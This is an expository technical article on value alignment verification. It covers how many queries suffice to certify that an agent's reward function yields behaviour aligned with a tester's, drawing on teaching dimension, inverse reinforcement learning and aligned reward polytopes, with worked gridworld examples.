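# How Many Test Queries Suffice to Certify That an Agent Shares a Reward Function

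## What sharing a reward function means and what a test may ask

Value alignment verification is the task of finding out, from a limited number of questions, whether an agent has the same values as the person testing it. The agent may be a robot, a driving program or a language model. "Values" here has the narrow meaning used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to act for reward. An agent's values are its reward function, which gives every situation a number for how good it is to be there. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) formalized the problem in *Value Alignment Verification*, and say they were the first to do so. They envisioned a short set of questions, like a driver's test, that a person can put to any agent.

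The number of questions a test needs depends on what the tester may ask and what the tester already knows about the agent. It ranges from one or two to cases where no finite number is enough.

### Environments, policies and values

An environment consists of a set of states, the actions available to the agent, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1. It does not include a reward function, so two agents can face the same environment but have different reward functions. An environment and a reward function R together form a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action in that state.

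Suppose a robot is in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a kitchen and the right door to a workshop, and the robot stays for good in whichever room it enters. The tester's reward function gives the hall 0, the kitchen 1 and the workshop 2. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of the same reward now, a reward two steps away for 0.81, and so on.

The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onward. Staying in the kitchen is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and staying in the workshop is worth 20. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that first takes action a and then follows the policy. In the hall, going left has a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and going right has one of 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. The optimal policy therefore goes right, and the best achievable value of the hall, V*(hall), is 18.

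A reward function for three rooms needs only three numbers. In larger environments, researchers usually describe each state by a few measured properties, called features, and calculate its reward by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. In one of Brown and colleagues' test worlds, the states are coloured squares, and three weights (50 for green, −1 for white, −50 for blue) determine the reward of every square.

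### Different numbers, same choices

The obvious test, asking the agent for its reward numbers and comparing them with the tester's, would fail agents that behave perfectly. Suppose the agent's rewards for hall, kitchen and workshop are 5, 15 and 25, ten times the tester's numbers plus five. The factor of ten multiplies every Q-value by ten, and the extra five in every state adds 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 to each. The agent's Q-values in the hall are 140 for left and 230 for right, so it goes right, as the tester wants.

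Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for any positive α and any constant c, the reward functions R and αR + c have the same optimal policies whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. The functions differ only in units, like dollars and cents. Amin and Singh call such functions behaviourally equivalent. Their check for equivalence is to shift and rescale each function so that its lowest reward is 0 and its highest is 1, then see whether the results match. The function (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). In the three rooms, the tester's rewards and the agent's both become (0, 0.5, 1).

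When rewards depend on moves between states and not only on the states themselves, more changes to the reward function leave the optimal policies the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that one such change is to add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the states. Along a path the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving −Φ of the starting state whatever the route. The paper also showed that any other change, apart from positive scaling and constant shifts, may make a worse policy look optimal unless one assumes more about the environment. A tester who has both reward functions in full can allow for these harmless changes by using a suitable distance. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proposes one called EPIC, which also bounds how much an optimal policy for one function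 can lose under the other. According to *STARC* (2023), EPIC maps all functions that differ only by such a Φ term to one representative, removes the scale, and measures the remaining difference.

Within a single environment, far more reward functions lead to the same behaviour. In the three rooms, behaviour depends only on whether the workshop has a higher reward than the kitchen. An agent with rewards of 100 for the hall, 1 for the kitchen and 2 for the workshop still goes right, because it has to leave the hall. If it could also wait in the hall, it would wait forever, for a value of 1,000, while the tester would still have it walk to the workshop. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called the existence of many reward functions that explain the same behaviour "degeneracy". The extreme case is the reward function that is zero everywhere, under which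 every policy is optimal.

Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguity about the reward's units, which no experiment can remove, from ambiguity that testing in another environment would resolve. In one of their mazes, an agent always takes the shortest way to a square x. This could be because only x rewards it, or because a square y along the way also rewards it a little. A second maze, with x at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, shows that the agent values y too. More questions in the original maze would not have shown this. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) show formally that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward function ambiguous.

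### Exact and approximate alignment

Brown and colleagues therefore define alignment by what the agent's policy achieves, scored with the tester's reward function R. A policy π′ is ε-aligned in an environment if

V*(s) − V^π′(s) ≤ ε for every state s,

where both values use R. Exact alignment is the case ε = 0. The agent's own numbers do not appear. A robot that goes right nine times in ten and left otherwise has a value of 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 9 = 17.1 in the hall, a loss of 0.9. It is aligned for ε = 1 and not exactly aligned. A robot that always goes left loses 9.

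The definition covers every state, so a mistake in a room that the robot almost never enters counts as much as one at the front door. The tolerance ε is in the same units as the tester's rewards. Doubling all the rewards doubles every loss, so a tolerance of 1 is meaningless without the scale of the rewards.

To get from an agent's reward function R′ to its behaviour, the tester needs an assumption. A rational agent, in the sense that Brown and colleagues use, takes only actions that are optimal under R′. Write OPT(R) for the set of all policies optimal under R. A rational agent is certain to be exactly aligned if OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R), that is, if everything the agent might regard as best is also best for the tester. (The aligned reward polytope, a region of weights in which this inclusion is guaranteed, is their tool for checking it.)

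The inclusion need only hold in one direction. A tester who is indifferent between the kitchen and the workshop can accept an agent that prefers the workshop. But a tester who prefers the workshop cannot rely on an indifferent agent, which may go through either door. Such an agent might happen to choose the workshop every time and lose nothing, but its reward function does not guarantee this. The phrase "sharing a reward function" is misleading in this respect, because an agent can satisfy a tester who would not satisfy the agent if their roles were swapped.

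### The certification problem

With these definitions the problem takes the form of a minimisation. Let Π be the class of agents that the test must handle, and let the tester choose questions from some permitted stock. Find the smallest set of questions T such that, for every policy π′ in Π:

- if π′ loses more than ε in some state, it passes T with probability at most δ_fp;
- if π′ loses at most ε in every state, it fails T with probability at most δ_fn.

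The first limit controls false passes and the second false fails. Either is easy to meet alone, the first by failing every agent and the second by passing every agent. For exact verification, Brown and colleagues set ε and δ_fp to zero, so no misaligned agent may pass, but they allow some aligned agents to fail. That priority is sensible for a safety test, though it means that failing the test does not necessarily prove misalignment.

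The tester writes one test for all the agents in Π, and the guarantee holds for each of them, including the worst case. It does not cover agents outside Π. Assuming that agents are rational does not by itself shrink the class, because every policy is rational under the all-zero reward function. The assumption is useful because it lets the tester extrapolate. If an agent's answers reveal its reward function, and the agent acts on that function, the tester can work out what it will do in states that no question mentioned. Without some such link, an answer about the hall gives the tester no information about any other room.

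### What a query may ask

The permitted queries range from reading all the agent's weights to observing one action. In the table, the agent is the one with rewards 5, 15 and 25, and k is the number of features. The counts come from Brown and colleagues, who assume a rational agent that shares the tester's features, except in the last row.

| Query type | An answer in the three rooms | What it reveals | Queries that suffice |
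|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 5, 15, 25 | The whole reward function | 1 |
| Reward of a state | Kitchen: 15 | One linear equation in the weights | At most k |
| Value | Going right: 230; workshop: 250 | The reward of one state, after a subtraction | At most k(d + 1), where d is the largest number of states one action can lead to |
| Preference between two paths | Workshop path over kitchen path | One inequality between sums of rewards | A number that grows with the logarithm of the accuracy sought |
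| Whole policy | Right in the hall, and the action in every other state | Inequalities for every state, with ties possible | 2, for approximate alignment, if the tester designs the environments |
| Single action | Right, on this occasion | That the agent sometimes goes right | No finite number for exact alignment of an arbitrary policy |

A Q-value is the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows, so the subtraction in the value row gives the hall's reward as 230 − 0.9 × 250 = 5. This works because rewards here depend only on the current state. If they may also depend on the next state, Q-values determine only an average over the possible next states, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A reward function that fits every Q-value in one environment can then be almost arbitrary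 in another with different transition probabilities.

One preference query is enough in the three-room example, since an agent that strictly prefers the workshop path must go right. The action query "which door?" is weaker because an indifferent agent may also answer "right", and so may the robot that goes left one time in ten.

Brown and colleagues call values explicit if their holder can write them down and implicit if the holder can only choose or act. The distinction applies to both the tester and the agent. A programmer who wrote a reward function is an explicit tester. An ordinary driver is an implicit one, because they can say which of two manoeuvres looks better but could hardly put a number on every traffic situation. With an implicit tester, a program has to estimate the tester's reward function from such choices before it can write questions for the agent, and errors in that estimate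 carry over into the test.

How much we can learn from a choice depends on which options were rejected. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, work this out for people who teach robots, and the same inequalities apply to an agent under test. In their example, a path to a goal can cross a rug or go round it. If the person compares two paths that both reach the goal and chooses the one that avoids the rug, this rules out every reward function that favours the rug, which is half the possibilities, but leaves open whether the goal is good. A full demonstration rules out more because the person chooses it over every other possible path, including those that miss the goal. Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations left the smallest region of possible weights after five pieces of feedback of each type, but comparisons left the smallest region when feedback was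 unlimited.

An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its reward function than one that never does. Skalse and colleagues consider an agent that errs more often when two options are close in value. If it picks the better option 73 per cent of the time, the gap in value is half as large as if it picks it 88 per cent of the time, so a tester can use the error rate to measure the gap. An agent that never errs reveals only how it ranks the options. The tester must ask the same question many times to estimate the error rate, and must also know how the errors arise.

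### Learning, evaluating and certifying

Learning an agent's reward function is harder than checking whether the agent is aligned. Amin and Singh give a procedure for learning it to within ε when the experimenter can design environments and observe the agent's whole policy in each. The number of experiments required is proportional to log(d/ε), where d is here the number of states, and the experimenter chooses each one based on earlier answers. The result is enough to certify alignment, but it includes much that certification doesn't need, such as how the agent rates the hall in the three-room example.

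Policy evaluation instead estimates how much reward the agent's policy would collect under the tester's reward function. This is usually averaged over starting states, and a good average can hide a large loss in a rare state. Ariu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes*, turn evaluation into the yes-or-no question of whether a given policy's value exceeds a threshold. This resembles certification, but their tester knows the policy and has to learn the transition probabilities by sampling, whereas Brown and colleagues' tester knows the environment and has to learn about the agent.

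Sampling can also replace the assumptions that the agent is rational and has a reward function. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, represent the tester's intention as a large population of requirements, each with its own measure of failure and acceptable level. They estimate how much worse a trained model does on the whole population than on the requirements used in training. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, their simplest method needs 3,506 fresh requirements and 70,120 test examples. However, the guarantee concerns an average violation, whereas Brown and colleagues' definition bounds the loss in every state.

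## How few answers can prove a known rule: thresholds, rankings and rules with one exception

The counting argument is easier to follow without reward functions, which require the tester to reason from answers to values and then from values to behaviour. Suppose instead that an agent follows a rule that assigns yes or no to every input. The tester knows which rule the agent should follow and all the other rules it might be following. The tester wants the shortest list of questions whose answers prove that the agent follows the right rule.

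Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, studied this number as a measure of how hard a rule is to teach. They start from a class C of rules over a common set of inputs. A teaching sequence for a rule is a list of inputs with their correct answers that fits this rule and no other rule in C. The teaching dimension of the class is the length needed for its most demanding rule:

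td(C) = max over rules c in C of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for c).

A tester with one particular rule in mind needs only a list long enough to prove that rule, which can be much shorter. In either case, the list must exclude every rival, meaning every other rule in the class. To exclude a rival, it must include at least one question to which the rival and the right rule give different answers.

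### A threshold among 1,000 points

The points are numbered from 1 to 1,000. A threshold rule answers "no" below some point and "yes" from that point on. There are 1,001 such rules, including "always yes" and "always no". In this example, the right rule switches to "yes" at 417.

Someone who does not know the threshold can find it by repeatedly asking about the middle of the remaining range. Ten yes/no questions are enough to tell the 1,001 rules apart, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and nine are too few, since they allow only 512 patterns of answers. A tester who already knows that the threshold is 417 needs only two questions, about 416 and 417. "Yes" at 417 excludes the 584 rules that switch later, and "no" at 416 excludes the 416 rules that switch earlier. Both questions are needed because a single answer can exclude rules on only one side of the threshold.

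Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, make the same comparison for a threshold anywhere between 0 and 1, which a learner has to locate to within 0.001. With random examples, the learner needs on the order of 1,000, because n random points lie about 1/n apart and the threshold could be anywhere in the gap around it. A learner that chooses its own questions, which is called active learning, needs about 10. A teacher who knows the threshold needs two examples, one just below it and one just above, however small the tolerance. (On a continuous line no finite number of examples fixes the threshold exactly, a problem that the version with 1,000 points avoids.)

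The gap between ten and two comes from knowing what the answer should be. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027) point out in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* that a learner who chooses a yes/no question cannot expect to gain more than one bit from it. A teacher who knows the target can pick a question whose answer eliminates far more than half of the possibilities. After "yes" at 417, there are 417 thresholds left. A learner who thought them equally likely would expect to learn little by asking about 416, because the chance of a "no" would be 1 in 417. The tester asks about 416 because an agent with the right rule will say "no", and that answer gives log₂ 417, or about 8.7 bits.

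### A ranking of ten items

Suppose the agent ranks ten items, and each question asks which of two items it ranks higher. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible rankings, so finding an unknown one takes at least 22 comparisons in the worst case (log₂ 10! rounded up). According to *Towards optimal sorting of 16 elements*, a known sorting method achieves the corresponding bound for every list of up to 11 items. The paper describes it as an open question whether 16 items need 45 or 46 comparisons.

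Confirming a known ranking is much easier to analyse. For ten items, the tester asks about first and second, second and third, and so on down the list, which makes nine comparisons. These are enough because rankings are transitive, so an agent that puts A above B and B above C must put A above C. All nine are necessary because if the tester skips comparing fourth and fifth, for example, a ranking with those two items swapped gives the right answer to every other comparison. Goldman and Kearns credit the tight bounds for teaching rankings to Goldman, Rivest and Schapire (1993), in *Learning Binary Relations and Total Orders*.

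Nine answers are enough only if the tester can assume that the agent has a ranking. If the agent might instead prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the tester can infer nothing about the other 36 pairs from those nine answers and has to ask about all 45. The tester needs more answers because there are more alternatives to rule out, even though the correct ranking is the same.

### Always right, or wrong once

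In the third case, the agent either answers all n inputs correctly or gets exactly one wrong. Goldman and Kearns use this class to show how large the teaching dimension can be. A correct answer on input 7 rules out only the possibility that the agent fails on that input, so the tester needs all n answers to prove that the agent is always right. No class of the same size can require more, since one well-chosen answer is always enough to rule out any single alternative.

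With n = 1,000, this class has 1,001 rules, as many as there are thresholds among 1,000 points. The table compares the three cases. For random questions, it gives the average number of independent draws, with repeats allowed, needed to prove the rule.

| Class of rules | Rules | Random questions, average | Chosen questions to find the rule, worst case | Answers to confirm the known rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
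| Threshold among 1,000 points | 1,001 | 1,500 | 10 | 2 |
| Ranking of 10 items | 3,628,800 | 127 | 22 | 9 |
| Right on all of 1,000 inputs, or wrong on one | 1,001 | 7,485 | 1,000 | 1,000 (for "always right") |

Finding a rule never takes fewer questions than the teaching dimension. Goldman and Kearns explain that once a search succeeds, its questions and answers fit only one rule, so they form a teaching sequence.

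"Always right" is about the simplest rule possible, but it takes the most answers to confirm. If we remove it from the class, each remaining rule takes only one answer. For example, a tester can confirm "wrong only on input 7" by asking about input 7. Goldman and Kearns prove that every class whose teaching dimension is as large as its size allows has one rule whose removal brings the teaching dimension down to 1. In this class, that rule is "always right", the one a tester would most want to confirm.

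Standard measures of how hard a class is to learn do not reflect this difference. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the rules in a class produce every combination of answers. It governs how many random examples a learner needs to find a rule that is right on most inputs. It equals 1 both for thresholds and for rules with at most one exception. Being right on most inputs is trivial in the one-exception class, because a learner that guesses "always right" without seeing any examples errs on at most one input in 1,000. Proving a rule in this class can take many answers only because the proof must cover every input.

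Tolerating a small probability of a false pass barely reduces the number of questions needed. If the tester picks k of the 1,000 questions at random, an agent with one exception passes with probability 1 − k/1,000, so keeping false passes to 5 per cent takes 950 questions. Stronger assumptions about the rivals help much more. If every agent that errs does so on at least 100 inputs, 29 random questions keep the probability of a false pass under 5 per cent, although certainty would still take 901.

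### Where complexity comes in

A more complex rule needs more answers only when its complexity creates more rival rules to eliminate. For rules of the form "approve if all of these conditions hold", with conditions drawn from a list of 20, Goldman and Kearns show that proving a rule with r conditions takes r + 1 answers, or 20 if the rule uses the whole list. The tester first presents a case in which only the r conditions hold. A "yes" proves that the agent requires nothing else. The tester then switches off each of the r conditions in turn, leaving the others on, and each "no" proves that the agent requires the missing condition. A rule with 12 conditions therefore needs 13 answers and one with three needs four, because each condition adds a rival rule that omits it.

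For rectangles in a grid, the number of answers needed does not depend on the rectangle's size or position, except that a rectangle touching the edge of the grid can need fewer. In two dimensions, six answers are enough: "yes" at two opposite corners and "no" just outside each of the four sides. In a 20-by-20 grid, these six answers exclude all but one of the 44,100 possible rectangles.

Goldman and Kearns also show that designing the shortest test is equivalent to the set-cover problem. Each question covers the rivals that its correct answer excludes, and the tester wants the fewest questions that together cover all the rivals. Finding the minimum is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. The tester can come within a logarithmic factor of the minimum by repeatedly choosing the question that excludes the most remaining rivals. To do this, the tester must be able to list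 the rivals, or at least count how many each question would exclude.

### Lessons and tests

Teaching dimension belongs to machine teaching, the study of how to choose training data that leads a learner to a model the teacher already has in mind. Zhu and colleagues define the task as finding the training set that minimizes some measure of teaching effort while bringing the learner's model within a given tolerance of the target. In Goldman and Kearns's special case, effort is the number of examples, the tolerance is zero and the learner keeps every rule that fits the data.

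In general, the best training set D depends on the learner. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a line through the origin, y = θx, whose target slope is θ = 2. A learner that uses ordinary least squares can learn the slope from one point on the line, x = 1 and y = 2. Ridge regression pulls its estimates toward zero. It calculates the slope from one point as xy/(x² + λ), where λ sets the strength of the pull, so with λ = 1 the same point produces a slope of 1. The teacher can still teach the correct slope with one example by giving the false value y = 4, which yields 4/2 = 2. If the teacher does not know λ, no finite training set is certain to teach the slope exactly.

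In that case the teacher can question the student first. In *Know Thy Student* (Wang, Wu and Goodman, 2022), a teacher asked a ridge-regression student five questions to estimate λ, and the student then learned with very little error. A teacher that guessed λ could leave the student with arbitrarily bad predictions. The five questions are meant to find an unknown value, so they are like the ten questions that locate a threshold, not the two that confirm it.

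In a certification test, which Brown and colleagues call machine testing, the tester supplies only the examples and checks the agent's answers, whereas a teacher supplies the answers too. The tester has no use for a false value like y = 4, because an agent with the right slope will answer 2. The tester also doesn't need to know how the agent learned, but the agent's rule must belong to the class and the agent must answer according to it.

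Under those conditions, the shortest teaching sequence and the shortest test have the same length. An agent that gives all the correct answers must be following the right rule if no other rule fits them, but if a rival rule also fits, an agent following the rival will pass too. Goldman and Kearns mention earlier work by Romanik and Smith on testing geometric shapes this way with a finite set of points. Romanik and Smith required only that any shape that passes is probably close to the target.

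The equality holds because Goldman and Kearns require a teaching sequence to work for every learner that considers only rules that fit the examples. They wanted to rule out collusion, such as a private code in which the choice of input identifies the rule. Later models of teaching allow some cooperation and need fewer examples. In non-clashing teaching, the teacher assigns a set of examples to each rule in advance, and for any two rules, at least one example in their combined sets must tell them apart. *Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* (Bhore, Khazaliya and Mc Inerney, 2026) describes this as the model that needs the fewest examples while still satisfying a standard ban on collusion.

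Under this condition, teaching "always right" in the one-exception class takes no examples instead of 1,000. The teacher shows only input 7 to teach "wrong on input 7", does the same for every other exception, and shows nothing to teach "always right". A student who knows the scheme and receives no examples concludes that there is no exception, since the teacher would have shown it. Even with such schemes, finding the shortest lesson can be hard. Khazaliya and Kuske (2026), in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, study rules that pick out a point and its direct neighbours in a network drawn without crossing links. They prove that two examples are always enough, down from the five that Bhore and colleagues had proved sufficient, but that deciding whether one is enough is NP-complete. A tester cannot reduce the number of queries this way, because the agent has not agreed to any scheme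 and asking it nothing gives no information about it.

Both lessons and tests also assume that the other party applies rules without error. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026), in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, measured what happens when this assumption fails. They asked GPT-5-nano, a small language model set to minimal reasoning, whether 5, 7, 11, 13 or 17 divides each number up to 1,000, asking each question 20 times. They then gave it numbers divisible by exactly one of the five and asked which one. On numbers where the model had made few errors in the direct checks, its error rate was below 10 per cent and often zero. On other numbers, it was often above 50 per cent. Stronger models made almost no mistakes on this task.

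Occasional slips make long tests unreliable. An agent that has the right rule but misapplies it on average once in 100 answers fails the two-question threshold test about 2 per cent of the time, but it passes the 1,000-question test for "always right" only about once in 23,000 attempts. A tester can repeat questions or allow a few errors, but a test that allows one wrong answer in 1,000 no longer excludes agents whose rule has one exception.

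### Fixed and adaptive tests

Binary search is adaptive, since each question depends on earlier answers, whereas the confirming tests above are all fixed lists. Making them adaptive would not shorten them. Suppose an adaptive procedure can certify the right rule. The tester already knows the correct answers, so they can work out in advance which questions the procedure would ask an agent that answers everything correctly, and use those questions as a fixed test. An agent that gives all the expected answers passes, as it would under the adaptive procedure, and any other agent fails.

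Kayal, Laplante and colleagues (2026) study the general problem in *Certification complexity of Boolean functions*. In terms of testing, suppose a sheet lists an agent's answers to all possible questions, and a function of that sheet determines whether the agent is acceptable. The tester has a reference sheet, must pass any agent whose sheet matches it, and must fail any agent whose sheet receives the opposite verdict from the reference sheet. Kayal and colleagues show that the best adaptive procedure needs exactly as many questions as the smallest fixed set of answers that guarantees the verdict. Choosing questions at random does not lower this number if the procedure may never err.

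The test may pass or fail acceptable agents whose answer sheets differ from the reference, and judging those agents correctly too is harder. Kayal and colleagues illustrate the difference with a function that requires at least one "yes" in every group of answers. Suppose an agent is acceptable if, in each of ten emergencies, it would take at least one of ten adequate measures. A tester who expects a particular measure in each emergency can use ten yes/no questions to certify an agent that takes those measures, but an equally acceptable agent that relies on other measures fails this test. To judge every agent correctly, the tester may need all 100 answers, because an agent might say "no" nine times in each emergency before its first "yes". Choosing questions based on earlier answers shortens the test for many agents, since the tester can move on to the next emergency after one "yes" and reject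 the agent after ten refusals in the same emergency. A fixed test must include all 100 questions to judge every agent correctly.

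## Checking a robot in one known gridworld

A reward function with k weights has infinitely many alternatives, one for each different choice of weights, so the tester cannot list them as they could with thresholds or rankings. But each alternative is a point in k-dimensional space, and one question about the agent's preferences can exclude half of that space. Brown and colleagues use this to certify a rational agent in a single environment that the tester knows completely, assuming that the agent's reward function is built from the same features as the tester's.

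### From choices to inequalities

Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a small gridworld. Four one-way corridors of white and grey cells each lead to an exit, and the robot has to choose one corridor. The tester's weights are −1 for a white cell and −4 for a grey cell, and the exits give 0. Every route ends, so the example leaves out discounting. The table gives the total reward of each corridor for the tester and for two agents with different weights.

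| Corridor | White cells | Grey cells | Tester (−1, −4) | Agent (−1, −3) | Agent (−1, −1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3 | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| East | 1 | 1 | −5 | −4 | −2.5 |
| South | 5 | 0 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| West | 3 | 1 | −7 | −6 | −4.5 |

The tester wants the robot to go north. Let w₁ be an agent's white weight and w₂ its grey weight. The agent prefers north to east if 3w₁ > w₁ + w₂, that is, if 2w₁ − w₂ > 0. It prefers north to south if 3w₁ > 5w₁, that is, if −2w₁ > 0. It prefers north to west if 3w₁ > 3w₁ + w₂, that is, if −w₂ > 0. An agent that satisfies all three inequalities will go north.

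The agent with weights (−1, −3) satisfies the constraints, since 2w₁ − w₂ = −2 + 3 = 1 and both weights are negative. It dislikes grey less than the tester does, but still enough to avoid it here. The agent with weights (−1, −1.5) fails because 2w₁ − w₂ = −2 + 1.5 = −0.5. It would take the short way east through the grey cell, at a loss of 2 to the tester.

The same calculation works in any environment with finitely many states and actions. The tester first finds an optimal policy π* for their own weights w. For each state s and action a, they then calculate Φ(s, a), the list of expected discounted feature totals if the robot takes a in s and follows π* from then on. In the corridors, Φ is the pair of cell counts. Multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results gives the Q-value, written w·Φ(s, a). If a is optimal in s and b is not, then a has the higher Q-value, so

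w·(Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0.

The tester writes one such inequality for each state and each pair of an optimal and a suboptimal action in that state, replacing their own weights w with the agent's weights w′. The weights that satisfy all the inequalities form the aligned reward polytope. For a robot with four actions, there are at most four inequalities per cell, which happens when two actions are optimal and two are suboptimal.

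Every face of this region passes through the origin, so the region is an unbounded wedge. Multiplying the agent's weights by ten keeps them inside it, as it should. Adding the same number to both weights can move them outside, because the exits stay at 0. For example, adding 2 to each of the tester's weights gives (1, −2), and an agent with those weights goes south to collect five white cells.

### Why consistent rewards are not enough

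Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterized all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, which Brown and colleagues call the policy's consistent reward set. For the policy "go north", the set consists of the weights with 2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0, −2w₁ ≥ 0 and −w₂ ≥ 0. These are the polytope's inequalities with equality allowed.

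Allowing equality also allows the all-zero reward function. An agent's weights of (0, 0) are consistent with going north, but the agent may still go west, which reduces the tester's reward by 4.

The other weights on the faces have a milder version of the same problem, so excluding only the all-zero function does not solve it. An agent with weights (−1, −2) is indifferent between north and east, and one with weights (0, −1) is indifferent between north and south. Either agent may choose a corridor that loses the tester 2 units of reward. Brown and Niekum (2018) overlooked these cases in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They claimed in their first proposition that any weights in the consistent set lead to zero loss, provided that the reward is not the same in every state. The weights (0, −1) are a counterexample, which the strict inequalities in the later paper exclude.

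Brown and Niekum's own gridworld shows how much an agent on a face can cost. It has two rows of three cells, with the exit at the top left, a grey cell next to it in the top row, and white everywhere else, including the exit. From the top right corner, the robot can go straight through the grey cell or take the longer way round along the bottom row. With a discount factor of 0.9, going round is at least as good if

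(1 + 0.9² + 0.9³)w₁ ≥ w₂, or 2.539w₁ ≥ w₂.

If white cells carry a penalty, the penalty for grey cells must be at least 2.539 times as large to justify the detour. The only other condition is w₁ ≤ 0, since otherwise the robot would stay on white cells forever. An agent with w₁ = 0 and a negative grey weight meets both conditions but gains nothing by leaving, so it may also stay forever. For a tester with weights (−1, −4), a robot that wanders over white cells forever loses 10, while one that starts just below the exit and leaves at once loses 1.9. The agent with w₁ = 0 may therefore leave the tester 8.1 worse off than a robot that exits immediately.

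### What the polytope guarantees

Brown and colleagues prove in three steps that an agent inside the polytope is aligned. Suppose the agent's weights satisfy every inequality. If the agent followed the tester's policy π*, switching in any state to an action that the tester considers suboptimal would make things worse by the agent's own reward function. By the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, a policy is optimal if no single change of action improves it, so π* is optimal for the agent as well. The agent's Q-values for π* are therefore its optimal Q-values, and by those values every action that the tester rejects is strictly worse than one that the tester accepts, so a rational agent never takes a rejected action.

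If the tester has exactly one best action in every state, as in the corridors, the polytope also contains every set of weights that guarantees alignment. Weights outside the polytope or on one of its faces violate some inequality, so π* is either not optimal for the agent or tied with a policy that the tester rejects.

Ties in the tester's own preferences can make the test stricter than alignment requires. Suppose an agent makes a single choice among three actions with feature totals (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the tester has weights (1, 1). The first two actions are worth 1 to the tester and the third is worth 0. Comparing each good action with the bad one gives the inequalities w₁ > 0 and w₂ > 0. An agent with weights (1, −1) fails the second inequality. But it values the three actions at 1, −1 and 0, so it always takes the first, and the tester loses nothing. Being inside the polytope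 is therefore sufficient for alignment here but not necessary, because the test requires the agent to prefer both good actions to the bad one, while the tester only needs it to choose one of them.

Ties can also let a misaligned agent pass when the task takes several steps, because the proof assumes that the agent has no reason to depart from π*. Suppose the tester again has weights (1, 1), and the robot can take a route with feature totals (2, 0) or walk into a second room, where it chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The tester prefers the first route, which is worth 2, because either choice in the room is worth 1. To calculate Φ for walking into the room, the tester needs a policy for the room, and both choices are optimal. If they pick (1, 0), the only inequality is 2w₁ − w₁ > 0, which an agent with weights (1, 3) satisfies. But this agent would choose (0, 1) in the room, for a reward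 of 3, so it walks in and the tester gets 1 instead of 2.

Assuming that the robot breaks the tie at random doesn't fix this. Walking in then has expected totals of (0.5, 0.5), and an agent with weights (1, 2.5) passes by 2 − 1.75 = 0.25 but still walks in. The tester can fix the problem by writing down the inequalities for every way of breaking the tester's ties. In this example, that adds 2w₁ − w₂ > 0, which both agents fail. One of the tie-breaks matches the agent's own preferences among the tester's optimal policies, and the proof is valid for that one. The number of tie-breaks can grow very quickly with the number of states. A tester who has the agent's weights can instead compute every action that is optimal for the agent and check that it is also optimal for the tester. Brown and colleagues mention such a brute-force check but avoid it because it requires solving the environment again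 for each agent, whereas the inequalities only have to be calculated once.

### Removing redundant questions

In the corridors, the tester can check each inequality by asking the agent to choose between two paths, north or east, north or south, and north or west. The third question is unnecessary because adding the first two inequalities gives (2w₁ − w₂) + (−2w₁) = −w₂ > 0, which is the third inequality. An agent that prefers north to both east and south must therefore prefer north to west.

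The other two comparisons are both necessary. An agent with weights (−1, −1.5) prefers north to south and to west, so only the comparison with east exposes it. An agent with weights (1, −1), which likes white cells, prefers north to east and to west but goes south, so only the comparison with south exposes it. Two preference questions are therefore enough to certify any rational agent in this gridworld, provided that its rewards depend only on these two features. An agent that also likes a charging point in the west corridor can answer both questions correctly and still go west.

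In larger environments, a program finds the redundant inequalities by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a weighted sum under linear constraints. In the procedure Brown and Niekum describe, the program first rescales the inequalities to a common length and discards duplicates and any whose coefficients are all zero. For each remaining inequality, it then calculates the most that weights satisfying the others could violate it. If no violation is possible, the program deletes the inequality as redundant. It needs to go through the list only once. To test w₂ ≤ 0, for example, the program maximizes w₂ subject to w₂ ≤ 2w₁ and w₁ ≤ 0. The maximum is 0, so it deletes w₂ ≤ 0. In Brown and Niekum's gridworld, the five cells other than the exit produce 15 inequalities, three for each cell, and only the two given above remain.

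This problem is easy, unlike finding the shortest test of a yes/no rule, because the polytope has only one minimal description, the list of its faces, and each face needs its own inequality. The set-cover problem comes up again when one question covers several inequalities at once, as a demonstration of a whole path does.

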